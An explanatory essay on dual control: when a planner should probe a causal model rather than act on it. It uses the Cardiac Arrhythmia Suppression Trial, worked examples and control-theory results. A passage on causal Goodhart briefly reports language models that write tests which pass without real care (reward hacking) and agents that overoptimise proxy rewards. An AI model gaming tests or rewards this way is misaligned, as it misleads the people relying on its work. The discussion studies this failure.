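# Dual control and deliberate experiments: when to test a causal model rather than act on it

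## Why can a planner be wrong about causes, and why is watching not enough?

Dual control is the part of control theory concerned with actions that both change a system and reveal how it works. It is needed wherever people or machines choose actions based on beliefs about cause and effect that may be mistaken, as doctors, engineers, central banks and software agents do. Each can act on its best guess, or give up some immediate benefit to find out whether the guess is right.

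Cardiologists in the 1980s faced that choice. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, contractions of the left ventricle that come before the chamber has filled. Survivors who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* retells the doctors' explanation, which was that the attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, the damage sets off extra beats, and extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a quivering that pumps no blood. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. Two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, were already sold in the United States for certain rhythm disorders. By April 1989 more than 200,000 people were taking them, according to the manufacturers' estimates in Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia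 Suppression Trial* (1989).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this inference. Its investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried the study drugs while wearing a portable heart monitor, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, or 75 per cent. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to continue with an active drug or take a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The patients on these drugs also had more of the events that doctors had hoped to prevent, with 33 arrhythmic deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests against 9 on placebo.

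The trial's safety board reviewed these figures on 11 April 1989, and the investigators halted both arms by the end of the month. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) published the full analysis in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Journal Watch summarised its totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A third drug, moricizine, had shown no clear harm by 1989, so the investigators went on testing it. They stopped that follow-up early too, because too many patients died of heart causes in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit had become unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

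### Seeing and doing

A planner here is any decision-maker, human or machine, that uses a model to predict the effects of its actions and chooses among them. The cardiologists had a causal model, which describes which variables affect which, and how strongly, in order to predict what happens when someone changes something. A causal graph draws such a model with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The cardiologists' graph ran from heart damage to extra beats to death. If nobody has measured the damage well, the same records also fit a graph in which heart damage has separate arrows to extra beats and to death, and no arrow joins the beats to death. In this second graph, damage is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together though neither affects the other. The beats are only a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the planner cares about.

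The two graphs imply different results under an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. This is written do(X = x). *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. Scrubbing the stains off does not prevent cancer.

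An invented example shows how much an observed link between two things can differ from the effect of changing one of them. Suppose that half of 1,000 survivors have light heart damage and half have heavy damage. Within a year, 2 per cent of those with light damage and 10 per cent of those with heavy damage die, and the extra beats don't affect anyone's risk. The extra beats have subsided in four out of five patients with light damage, but in only one out of five with heavy damage.

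| Heart damage | Deaths, beats suppressed | Deaths, beats frequent | Deaths, all patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 8 of 400 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Heavy | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Both | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 42 of 500 (8.4%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

In the bottom row, P(death | beats suppressed) is 3.6 per cent and P(death | beats frequent) is 8.4 per cent. Someone who reads only that row may conclude that suppression would prevent more than half of the deaths in the second group. But P(death | do(suppress)) is the death rate if the beats were suppressed in all 1,000 patients. Their hearts would be as damaged as before, so 60 would die, the same 6 per cent as without the intervention.

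Both calculations use the same death rates and differ only in the weights. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write the interventional one as

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ P(l) × P(Y | a, l),

where the sum runs over the values l of the confounder. Here that is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. Watching puts P(l | a) in place of P(l): it weights light and heavy damage by their shares among the patients whose beats happened to be quiet, so the sum becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

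In a later analysis of the trial's patients, the rate of arrhythmic death was about two-fifths lower among people whose extra beats were easy to suppress than among people whose beats were hard to suppress. Although easy suppression predicted a lower risk of arrhythmic death, keeping the beats down with encainide or flecainide still raised the death rate.

Confounding can explain why suppressing extra beats did no good, but not why deaths more than doubled. To explain the added deaths, the graph must include a path from the drug to death that bypasses the number of extra beats. The operation do(suppress) changes only that number, while a drug can have other effects. Maloney suggested that the drug might turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make fibrillation easier to trigger when the heart ran short of blood. Cardiac deaths without arrhythmia were also higher, with 17 on the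 drugs and 5 on placebo in the final analysis, and the mechanism remained unknown. If the drug in the invented example directly adds three percentage points of risk, P(death | do(give drug)) is 9 per cent, compared with the 3.6 per cent estimated from the records.

Watching is sometimes enough. A planner that has recorded the heart damage can compare cases with the same damage, as the first two rows of the table do, and see that the beats make no difference. According to Wang and colleagues, this requires that there be no unmeasured confounder and that every level of the measured ones include both treated and untreated cases. Before the trial, researchers had adjusted for the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out at each beat, and frequent extra beats still went with higher mortality. Perhaps the ejection fraction was too coarse a measure of damage, or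 perhaps the beats did carry some danger and the drugs' own harm outweighed it. Records of untreated patients could not have shown that harm. Some causal graphs also imply the same pattern of observations as each other, so watching for longer cannot distinguish them.

An experiment is an action that the planner chooses at least partly to learn from its outcome. It avoids the confounder's influence even when nobody has thought of that confounder. In the trial, a random draw decided who stayed on a drug, so heart damage no longer influenced treatment and the two groups differed only by chance and by what they took. The result holds for the people in the experiment, but the investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether it applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended it to kinds of heart disease that the trial never covered.

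Mistaking a correlation for a cause can also stop a planner from doing something harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a woman whose potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and suffer migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days. If she intervenes to set her diet, the chance is 0.26 either way, so giving up bananas would not help.

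### Causal Goodhart

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier taxonomy by Garrabrant and distinguishes several ways this happens. The cardiologists' mistake is an example of causal Goodhart, in which a planner changes a measure because it has correlated with the goal, but the change either fails to affect the goal or alters the relation between the two.

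A proxy that is useful for selecting patients can mislead a planner who intervenes to change it. A hospital can sensibly send patients with few extra heartbeats home early, since they have healthier hearts on average. But if it suppresses the extra beats with a drug, it gets the same readings without making the hearts any healthier.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct example, a teacher alters the grades, which raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. They also describe a teacher who drills general test-taking skill, a common cause of the scores on two different tests. Both scores may well rise, but they are likely to be less correlated, so one score becomes a poorer guide to the other. A planner's model can also start out correct and become wrong when the planner acts on it. For example, a model of wind speeds can be accurate until someone uses it to build enough windmills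 to change the wind.

The same problem occurs in machine learning. Code with tests tends to be correct because careful programmers write tests, but *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes language models that write passing tests without that care. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model (a learned stand-in for human judgement) may come to favour length. Optimising against it then produces longer answers of the same quality.

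Errors of this kind do more harm when the planner is a stronger optimiser. A weak optimiser moves the proxy a little and by familiar means, which often work through the common cause and so also help the goal. A strong one searches more widely for ways to move the proxy and pushes it further, which increases any side effects and leads to conditions where nobody has checked the correlation. The heart trial included only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the beats, so the excess deaths occurred where the proxy was best controlled.

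Experiments with artificial agents point the same way. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine pairings of an environment with a faulty reward, mostly by varying model size. More capable agents tended to earn less of the true reward, and in four pairings the true reward dropped sharply past some threshold. This happened even though the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal counterpart, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. An agent with limited enough capabilities can still improve on the present state of affairs.

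Both results concern a badly specified goal, whereas the cardiologists had a good goal but the wrong causal model. The same mechanism applies, because in both cases the planner acts on something whose link to the goal it has misjudged. But this does not always cause harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on how the extreme gaps between measure and goal are distributed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds that stronger optimisation does not always lower performance on the goal, and that a proxy needs validation under the interventions it will guide, so a high correlation in old records is not enough.

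### Acting, testing, watching and asking

A planner that doubts its model can act on it anyway, run an experiment, wait and watch, or ask someone who knows.

Waiting would probably not have helped the cardiologists much. Many people were already taking the drugs, but without a comparable group not taking them, the cardiologists could not tell deaths caused by the drugs from deaths caused by the disease.

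Asking takes little effort, but it gives the planner someone else's causal model, including its errors. In this case, marketing had influenced the advice. Maloney complained that journal advertisements had played down the drugs' capacity to provoke arrhythmias. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses Holman's view that the whole episode was massive sponsorship bias and does not prove statistical evidence superior to reasoning about mechanisms. Holman may well be right about how the belief spread, but a randomised comparison showed that the belief was wrong. After that, asking was the best option for everyone else treating such patients, because the comparison had already been done.

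Whether a planner should test its causal model or act on it depends on its belief, meaning the probabilities it currently gives to the different ways the system might work, and on how harmful mistakes would be. Planners are commonly judged by regret, the total loss they incur beyond that of a planner that knew the true system from the start.

In another invented case, a drug either raises the death rate by three percentage points or lowers it by three, and 100,000 patients will arrive one after another. Giving the drug to everyone means a regret of 3,000 deaths if it is harmful and none if it helps. Withholding it from everyone reverses those figures. The planner could instead randomise the first 4,000 patients, half to each arm, and treat the rest according to the result. If the trial gives the right answer, 2,000 people will have had the worse option and the regret is 60 deaths, whether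 the drug helps or harms. For a planner who is 90 per cent sure that the drug helps, the expected regret is 300 deaths from treating everyone, 2,700 from treating nobody and 60 from the trial. Treating everyone at once is better than running the trial only if the planner is more than 98 per cent sure that the drug helps.

Treating everyone is exploitation, because the planner takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. Randomising is exploration, because the planner accepts a worse expected result for some patients to choose better for later ones. The two conflict because the same patient cannot both get the option that looks best and serve as the comparison. The example favours exploration, since the trial's result is always correct, nobody waits for it to finish, and 96,000 people are left to benefit. With only 5,000 patients, the same trial would still lead to 60 extra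 deaths, while the planner that is 90 per cent sure could treat everyone at an expected regret of 15 deaths.

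## How does dual control theory weigh acting against probing?

The planner with 100,000 patients could finish its experiment before acting on the result. Someone who steers a chemical plant or an economy seldom has a separate trial period, so they have to learn while acting. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this problem in 1960 and named it dual control. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) describes the controller's two jobs as directing the process towards the objective and probing it, which means disturbing it to learn how to control it better later.

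An action has a dual effect if it changes both the system and the planner's later uncertainty about it. In Corva's example, a planner steers an object and reads its position from a noisy sensor. Before the next reading, the planner's estimate of the position has a variance (an average squared error) of 2. If the sensor's noise has a variance of 1 everywhere, the reading reduces the planner's variance to 0.67 wherever the object goes, so steering has no dual effect. If the noise variance is instead 1 + x², where x is the position, steering does have a dual effect, because the reading leaves a variance of 0.67 when the object stays at 0 and 1.43 when it moves to 2.

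Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, distinguishes accidental learning, which comes from actions chosen for other reasons, from deliberate learning. What Tse calls a "feedback" controller uses past measurements but does not account for future ones, while a "closed-loop" controller also accounts for what it will be able to measure later. Only a closed-loop controller probes deliberately, because the benefit of a probe comes entirely through later decisions.

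### Planning over beliefs

The mathematics is easiest to follow in a model with one unknown number:

y = θu + e.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, chose a model that keeps the dual effect and removes almost everything else. The planner chooses the action u and observes the outcome y. The noise e is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The unknown θ is the strength of the causal effect of u on y, and no confounder can distort this relation because the planner sets u itself.

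Suppose the planner's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean m, its best estimate, and variance P. After one action and one observation, the new values are

m' = m + [Pu / (1 + Pu²)] × (y − um),

P' = P / (1 + Pu²).

The term y − um is the difference between the outcome and the forecast, and the fraction in front of it determines how far the estimate moves in response. The second formula is easier to read as 1/P' = 1/P + u², where 1/P is the precision of the estimate. An action of zero adds no precision, doubling the action adds four times as much, and the action's direction makes no difference. The outcome y does not appear in this formula, so the planner can calculate before acting how uncertain its estimate will be afterwards, although it cannot know what the estimate will be.

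The pair (m, P) is the belief state. It contains everything in the history that matters for later decisions, so the planner can treat it as part of the state of the system and plan over it. The method for doing so is dynamic programming, which starts with the last decision and works backwards. At each step it solves the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

J(m, P) = min over u of { g(m, P, u) + E[J⁺(m', P')] }.

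Here J(m, P) is the lowest expected cost from now to the end for a planner with that belief, and g is the expected cost of the present period. J⁺ is the corresponding lowest cost from the next period on, and E averages it over the outcomes that the planner considers possible. The action appears in both terms because it affects the present cost and determines how precise the next belief will be. The equation contains no separate reward for information, which has value only if it lowers later costs.

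The simplest alternative is certainty equivalence, in which the planner acts as if its estimate m were the true value of θ. This ignores the effect of u on the second term.

Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, solve a case with two periods exactly. The cost in each period is u² + 2θu + 2θ², which is the same as (u + θ)² + θ². A planner that knew θ would therefore play −θ. In the last period there is no later decision to learn for, so the planner plays −m and expects a cost of m² + 2P. When this result goes into the Bellman equation for the first period, the quantity to minimise is

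u² + 2mu + P / (1 + Pu²),

plus a constant. The first two terms together are smallest at u = −m, the certainty-equivalent action. The third is the variance that will remain in the second period, and it falls as u grows in either direction.

If m is 0 and P is 2, the certainty-equivalent planner chooses 0 and learns nothing, while the best first action is 0.71 or −0.71. The certainty-equivalent planner has an expected regret of 2 in each period, or 4 in all. The probing planner has an expected regret of 2.5 in the first period, because it pushes in an arbitrary direction. But the probe halves P, so expected regret falls to 1 in the second period, for a total of 3.5. When m is 0, probing lowers total expected regret only if P is greater than 1, the variance of the noise. If m is 1 and P is still 2, the best action is about −1.28 and the certainty-equivalent planner chooses −1. The larger action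 reduces total expected regret by only 0.12, since the planner already learns a good deal from an action of −1.

Reducing variance is worth less than it may seem, because the average of m'² + P' always equals m² + P. Any variance the planner removes from P becomes variance in the new estimate. In the two-period case, the second-period cost is m² + 2P, so removing one unit of variance lowers the expected cost by 2 through P and raises it by 1 through m², a net reduction of 1. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson work this out for any future cost of the form m² + λP. Information is valuable if λ is above 1, worthless if it equals 1 and harmful if it is below 1. A correctly calculated future cost can't make free information harmful, since the planner could always ignore it. An approximate one can, and a planner that relies on it will avoid learning.

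### Why the exact solution is out of reach

Adding a third period makes even this small problem too hard to solve algebraically. The best action in the middle period has to satisfy (u + m)(1 + Pu²)² = P²u, a fifth-degree equation with no general solution formula. To choose the first action, the planner would then have to average the resulting cost over every possible first outcome.

A computer can still build a table of costs for many values of m and P, but the table grows very fast with the number of unknowns. Tse describes a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. Even if a normal distribution describes the belief well enough, specifying that distribution takes nine means and 45 variances and covariances. A table with ten values for each of these 54 numbers would have 10⁵⁴ entries. Tse adds that describing the belief exactly may take infinitely many numbers, or a list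 that gets longer with every observation.

Proving that a solution exists is easier than computing it. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a version that runs forever and discounts later costs. They prove that an optimal policy exists and that repeatedly applying the Bellman equation converges on the optimal cost, with each step multiplying the error by at most the discount factor. Their proof replaces the normal noise with discrete noise of the same mean and variance, and they leave open how far the two solutions differ. The proof also doesn't reduce the size of the table.

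Some problems become tractable if the planner guards against the worst case instead of averaging over a belief. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) gives an explicit rule for a system with a single input whose effect is unknown. Under certain conditions, the rule keeps the total cost below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance, whichever model in a given set is true. It needs only the current state and a running sum built from past data. It also sets a minimum for the average squared input when the system would otherwise drift too far, so a planner that follows it cannot stop acting just because it is unsure.

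### Caution against probing

In the two-period example, uncertainty never made the planner act more cautiously, because the cost function added the unknown θ to the action. More often, the unknown effect multiplies the action, so a bigger action makes the result less predictable.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show the difference with a system that follows x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + noise. The planner wants to keep x near zero and pays U times u² for effort. Its belief about b has mean μ and variance σ². The certainty-equivalent action is

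u = −aμx / (U + μ²),

and the action that minimises the expected cost of the next step is

u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²).

The extra σ² in the denominator adds caution, making the planner act more gently because it does not know how strongly the system will respond. If a, x, U and μ are all 1 and σ² is 10, certainty equivalence gives an action of −0.5 and caution gives −0.083. If b is really 2, the best action is −0.4, so the cautious planner does far too little.

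The planner also learns less from the cautious action. With a noise variance of 0.1, the certainty-equivalent action would reduce the variance of b from 10 to about 0.4, while the cautious one would reduce it only to 5.9. As σ² grows, the cautious action shrinks towards zero and the planner neither acts nor learns, which control theorists call the turn-off phenomenon. The formula is correct for the last decision, when the planner can no longer use anything it learns, but it wrongly treats every earlier decision the same way.

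Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, derived an approximate cost in which both considerations appear:

J = J(deterministic) + J(caution) + J(probing).

The planner chooses the action that minimizes the sum of a deterministic part, a caution part and a probing part. The deterministic part is the cost of effort and of the path the system would follow if the planner's best predictions were exact. The caution part covers the uncertainty about the next state before it is measured and the random shocks still to come, weighted by how much they would raise the cost. The probing part covers the uncertainty that will remain when the planner makes its later decisions, weighted by how much that uncertainty will add to the cost, so its weights approximate the value of future information. A larger action tends to raise the caution part and lower the probing part.

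They tested this on a problem with two decisions:

x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + c + v(k), for k = 0 and 1.

The system starts at x(0) = 0 and the planner wants it to stay there, but the constant c pushes it away in each period. The planner knows a and c and observes x exactly, but does not know b, the effect of its own action. The term v is random noise. In most of the cases studied, the total cost is half the sum of x(1)², x(2)² and r times the square of each action.

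In Case IV, a is 0.7, c is 3.5, r is 0.2 and the noise has a variance of 0.2. The belief about b has mean 0 and variance 0.5, so the planner knows that its action probably does something but has no idea in which direction. Certainty equivalence sets b to its mean of zero, which makes every action wasted effort, so the planner does nothing. It learns nothing about b from an action of zero, so its estimate is still zero in the second period and it again does nothing. The state goes to 3.5 and then to 0.7 × 3.5 + 3.5 = 5.95. Half the sum of the squares is 23.8, and the noise adds about 0.25, which gives a cost of about 24.1.

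Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated 10,000 runs for each candidate first move. The best was 1.67, with an average cost of 17.60. By symmetry, −1.67 would do equally well. The move raises the expected cost of the first period by about 1.0 and lowers that of the second by about 7.5. It cuts the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06.

The probe can lower the total cost even when it pushes the state the wrong way. If b is really 0.7 and there is no noise, the first move drives the state up to 4.67, when doing nothing would have left it at 3.5. But the planner then estimates b at 0.61 and responds with a second move of −6.5, which brings the state down to 2.2. The total cost is 17.9. If b is −0.7, the first move happens to push the state the right way, and the total is only 6.8. Both totals are below 23.8, the cost of doing nothing without noise.

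Case I has the same a, c and noise, but it penalizes effort more heavily, with r equal to 1. The estimate of b is −0.5, so the planner now has some idea of which way to push. Certainty equivalence gives a first move of 2.53, but the best first move is 1.63. The variance of the next state, which comes from the noise and uncertainty about b, is 3.4 after a move of 2.53 and 1.5 after a move of 1.63. The smaller move still reveals a good deal about b, so caution outweighs probing here.

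For three of the seven cases, the table compares the first moves of five methods with the best first move. Open-loop feedback plans all its moves as if no more data would arrive, makes the first one, and then plans again with the new data. The economists MacRae and Chow had each proposed an adaptive method.

| Method | Case I: first move (cost) | Case IV: first move (cost) | Case VII: first move (cost) |
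| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty equivalence | 2.53 (18.16) | 0 (24.10) | 0.34 (0.656) |
| Open-loop feedback | 1.71 (17.24) | 0 (24.10) | 0.49 (0.633) |
| MacRae | 1.74 (17.25) | 0 (24.10) | −0.10 (0.680) |
| Chow | 2.00 (17.40) | 0 (24.10) | 0.32 (0.659) |
| Bar-Shalom and Tse | 1.33 (17.35) | 2.40 (18.70) | 0.08 (0.681) |
| Best first move | 1.63 (17.23) | 1.67 (17.60) | 0.85 (0.605) |

No approximate method was best in every case. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method was the only one that probed in Case IV, where it cut the cost by more than a fifth, but it did worse than certainty equivalence in Case VII. Open-loop feedback came closest to the optimum in Cases I and VII, and MacRae's or Chow's method came closest in the other four, often by a tiny margin. Bar-Shalom and Tse suspected that open-loop feedback did well because the horizon was short. With two periods, only one later decision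 can benefit from a probe.

They also wrote that caution dominated probing in every case except Case IV. Their figures for Case VII are hard to reconcile with that, since the best first move there is more than twice the certainty-equivalent one. The objective in that case did not penalize the state after the first period, so a large first move carried little penalty.

### Approximate dual controllers

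Bar-Shalom and Tse's method evaluates each candidate action by expanding around a nominal path, which is the path the system would follow after that action if the current estimates were exact and there were no noise. The planner calculates how much small departures from this path would add to the loss, and how far future measurements would reduce the uncertainty along it. It can calculate that reduction in advance for the same reason that P' did not depend on y. It then chooses the action with the lowest loss. This keeps caution, probing and an estimate of the future value of information, but the estimate is reliable only near the nominal path. In Case IV the method probed too hard, with a first move of 2.40 where 1.67 was best.

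An approach that takes less computation adds an information bonus to the certainty-equivalent cost. The planner predicts the variance of each parameter after each action, sums the variances, and adds the sum to the cost after multiplying it by a fixed weight. This method keeps probing but drops caution. It also ignores the future value of information, because the weight is the same whether or not a parameter will ever matter.

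Klenske and Hennig compared the two approaches in four small simulations, with 50 runs of each. They also extended the nominal-path method from linear systems to flexible machine-learning models, including a small neural network. The table gives average costs, including those for an "oracle" that had the true parameters.

| Simulation | Oracle | Certainty equivalence | With information bonus | Approximate dual control |
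| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unknown effect, two periods | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| A free period for exploring | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| One relevant and one irrelevant parameter | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Parameters that may drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In the second simulation, a cart on a track with unknown slopes first had to stay still. Its position then did not matter for a few steps, after which it had to move precisely to several targets. The dual controller waited until position did not matter and then explored vigorously. The bonus controller explored from the start, when errors were heavily penalized, because its objective did not account for the later chance to explore with a lower penalty. The certainty-equivalent controller never explored, and still had a poor model when the cart had to move.

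The third simulation had two unknown slopes, but the cart's route crossed only one. The dual controller probed that slope, while the bonus controller sometimes probed the other. In the fourth, the controllers' model allowed the slopes to change over time, so uncertainty about any slope grew while the cart was elsewhere. The bonus controller's cost was so high because it kept leaving its target to update estimates it no longer needed.

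The information bonus did worse than no deliberate exploration in all four simulations. A better weight might have reduced the damage, but no single weight could have specified when to explore or which slope to study. Approximate dual control had a modest advantage over certainty equivalence in two of the four. In the third simulation the advantage was 1.4, while the costs of individual runs had a standard deviation of more than 5. Klenske and Hennig describe the systems as very simple and use them mainly to show how the controllers' behaviour differs.

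Other methods build on model predictive control, in which the planner chooses actions for the next several steps, carries out the first and then plans again. An ordinary adaptive version updates its model between plans but makes each plan as if the model will not change. Dual versions simulate the future learning when they plan.

*Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment* (2025) describes a controller that keeps a set of all the parameter values the data have not yet ruled out. For each series of planned actions, it predicts the measurements that would follow if its current estimate were right, and removes the parameter values that those measurements would exclude. The size of the remaining set depends on the plan, so the controller can choose actions that shrink it. The controller therefore still probes, and it accounts for some of the future value of information,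 up to the end of the planning horizon. But because the simulated measurements always agree with the current estimate, it plans only for a reduction in uncertainty and does not consider that it might find its estimate was wrong.

Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, include a predicted worst-case cost in the quantity that the controller minimises. This makes the controller cautious. It also directs probing towards the uncertainties that matter most, because learning about a parameter lowers the worst-case cost only if the parameter affects performance. A bonus on total variance does not direct probing in this way. The controller keeps states and actions within their limits throughout.

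Wang, Colin and colleagues handle longer problems more simply, by solving the two-period problem afresh in every period. This still allows for probing, but counts the value of information only for the next decision. They found the results encouraging in ten-period simulations against five other methods, including certainty equivalence and random exploration that fades over time. They warn that no such approximation is sure to beat the others over a long horizon.

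Slow computation used to be a serious obstacle. In the 1970s, a complete run of Bar-Shalom and Tse's method on a problem with 20 periods, three state variables and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108, a mainframe computer. The controller in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed at most 83 microseconds per decision on a processor of the kind built into vehicles. It looks only one step ahead, though, so the comparison overstates the gain in speed.

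Their test problem is an electric car that has to find its best cruising speed, a compromise between saving energy and making progress, while wind, load and road resistance are unknown. The controller maintains several estimates of how speed affects performance. For each possible action it simulates how a new measurement would change these estimates, and then minimises

(predicted speed − average estimate of the best speed)² + variance of the estimates of the best speed.

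The first term directs the car and the second rewards probing. In simulation, the cumulative regret was 0.47. It was 2.99 for an older version that took a simple gradient step instead of solving the problem at each moment. A third method, which finds the optimum by constantly varying the speed, kept oscillating around it.

Dong and colleagues present the two terms as parts of a single expected tracking error. But an exact calculation over one step would contain no reward for probing, because any variance that the measurement removed would reappear as spread in the new estimate, as with m'² + P' above. Their second term remains because the controller replaces the unknown measurement with its predicted value. The term is in effect an information bonus, but more targeted than the one Klenske and Hennig tested, since it counts only uncertainty about the best speed. There is no separate caution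 term. The weight on the variance is always one, although a more accurate estimate could be worth far more than that on a long drive, where it would improve many later decisions, and is worth nothing just before the car stops.

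## When does ordinary action teach enough by itself?

A planner has no reason to probe if none of its actions can change how much it learns. The best-known example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, which has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. The planner knows how the system responds to its actions, but it sees the state only through a noisy sensor. With one state variable, the system is

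x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t), y(t) = x(t) + v(t),

where w is a random disturbance and v is sensor noise. If the planner's estimate of the present state is x̂, it predicts that the next state will be ax̂ + bu. The error in this prediction is a(x − x̂) + w. The action has dropped out, because the planner knows b and can allow exactly for what its own push did. How far the next reading reduces the error depends only on a and the noise variances. Certainty equivalence is therefore optimal.

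Bar-Shalom and Tse turned this into a general no-dual-effect condition, which requires that the distribution of the estimation error, given everything the planner has observed, does not depend on past actions. For the models and costs they considered, certainty equivalence is optimal whenever this condition holds. They also argued that it is optimal only if the condition holds. As Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson recount, Derpich and Yüksel later found a subtle error in that argument, gave a counterexample, and showed that a weaker condition is enough. Under the weaker condition, the error has to be independent of past actions only across a restricted class of policies.

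An action can therefore have a dual effect without giving the planner any reason to probe. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson show this in their model y = θu + e. Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition fails there, because the action changes P. But the variance removed from P reappears in the new estimate, and for a future cost J(m, P) the two effects cancel exactly when

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m².

The left side is how fast the future cost rises with uncertainty, and the right side is how fast it rises as the estimate spreads out. This is the heat equation. Where it holds, the expected future cost does not depend on the action, so the certainty-equivalent action is optimal in that step of the Bellman equation.

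The solutions can be interpreted by averaging the future cost for each known value of θ over the planner's belief. If this average equals J, the planner would gain nothing even from learning θ exactly. This is why information was worthless when the future cost was m² + P, which is the average of θ² over the planner's belief. In another of their examples, the future cost is max(P − γ, 0), so uncertainty does no harm once P is below the threshold γ. The planner benefits from probing while P is above γ and can stop once P falls below it, even though larger actions would still make its estimate more precise.

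Their result covers a single step with a given future cost. To prove certainty equivalence optimal for a whole problem, one would have to show that it is optimal at every step.

### The square-root rate

The planner's problem is harder if it does not know a and b. Suppose it can now measure the state x exactly and wants to minimize a cost that is quadratic in x and in its control u, as in the linear-quadratic regulator. A planner that knew a and b would choose u = −kx, where the gain k depends on both.

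*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives an example that can be reduced to one variable. Suppose the state follows x(t+1) = ax + bu + w, where u is the planner's action and w is noise, and the cost in each period is 0.82x² + u². If a is 0.6 and b is 1, the best rule is u = −0.3x, and the state then follows x(t+1) = 0.6x − 0.3x + w = 0.3x + w. If instead a is 0.3 and b is 0, the action has no effect, but the state under the same rule still follows 0.3x + w. However long the planner keeps to this rule, it cannot tell from its records whether its actions do anything. If they do nothing, the best action is zero, and following the rule adds about 11 per cent to the planner's costs.

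As with the medical records, the planner needs cases where different actions were taken in the same state. A fixed rule never produces them, but adding random noise to the action does.

We can roughly estimate the right amount of noise, ignoring constant factors. Suppose the planner adds noise of variance s in each of T periods.

- The noise costs about s per period, or Ts in all.
- In the earlier model an action u added u² to the precision of the estimate, so noise of variance s adds about s per period. After T periods the squared error of the estimate is about 1/(Ts).
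- Costs are flat near the optimum, so a small error in the gain raises the cost per period by about the square of the error. Over T periods this comes to T × 1/(Ts) = 1/s.

The sum Ts + 1/s is smallest at s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. With 10,000 periods, the best noise variance is 0.01 and the regret is about 200. A variance ten times larger or ten times smaller would raise the regret to 1,010.

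Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no method can improve on this rate in general. For every sufficiently non-degenerate system and every learning method, there is a nearby system on which the method's expected regret is at least of order √T. Their proof uses pairs of systems like the two above. A planner must stay close to the optimal rule to keep regret low, but the closer it stays, the harder it is to tell the two systems apart. Researchers had conjectured that regret could grow only logarithmically, because it can in many simpler problems whose loss functions have this kind of curvature.

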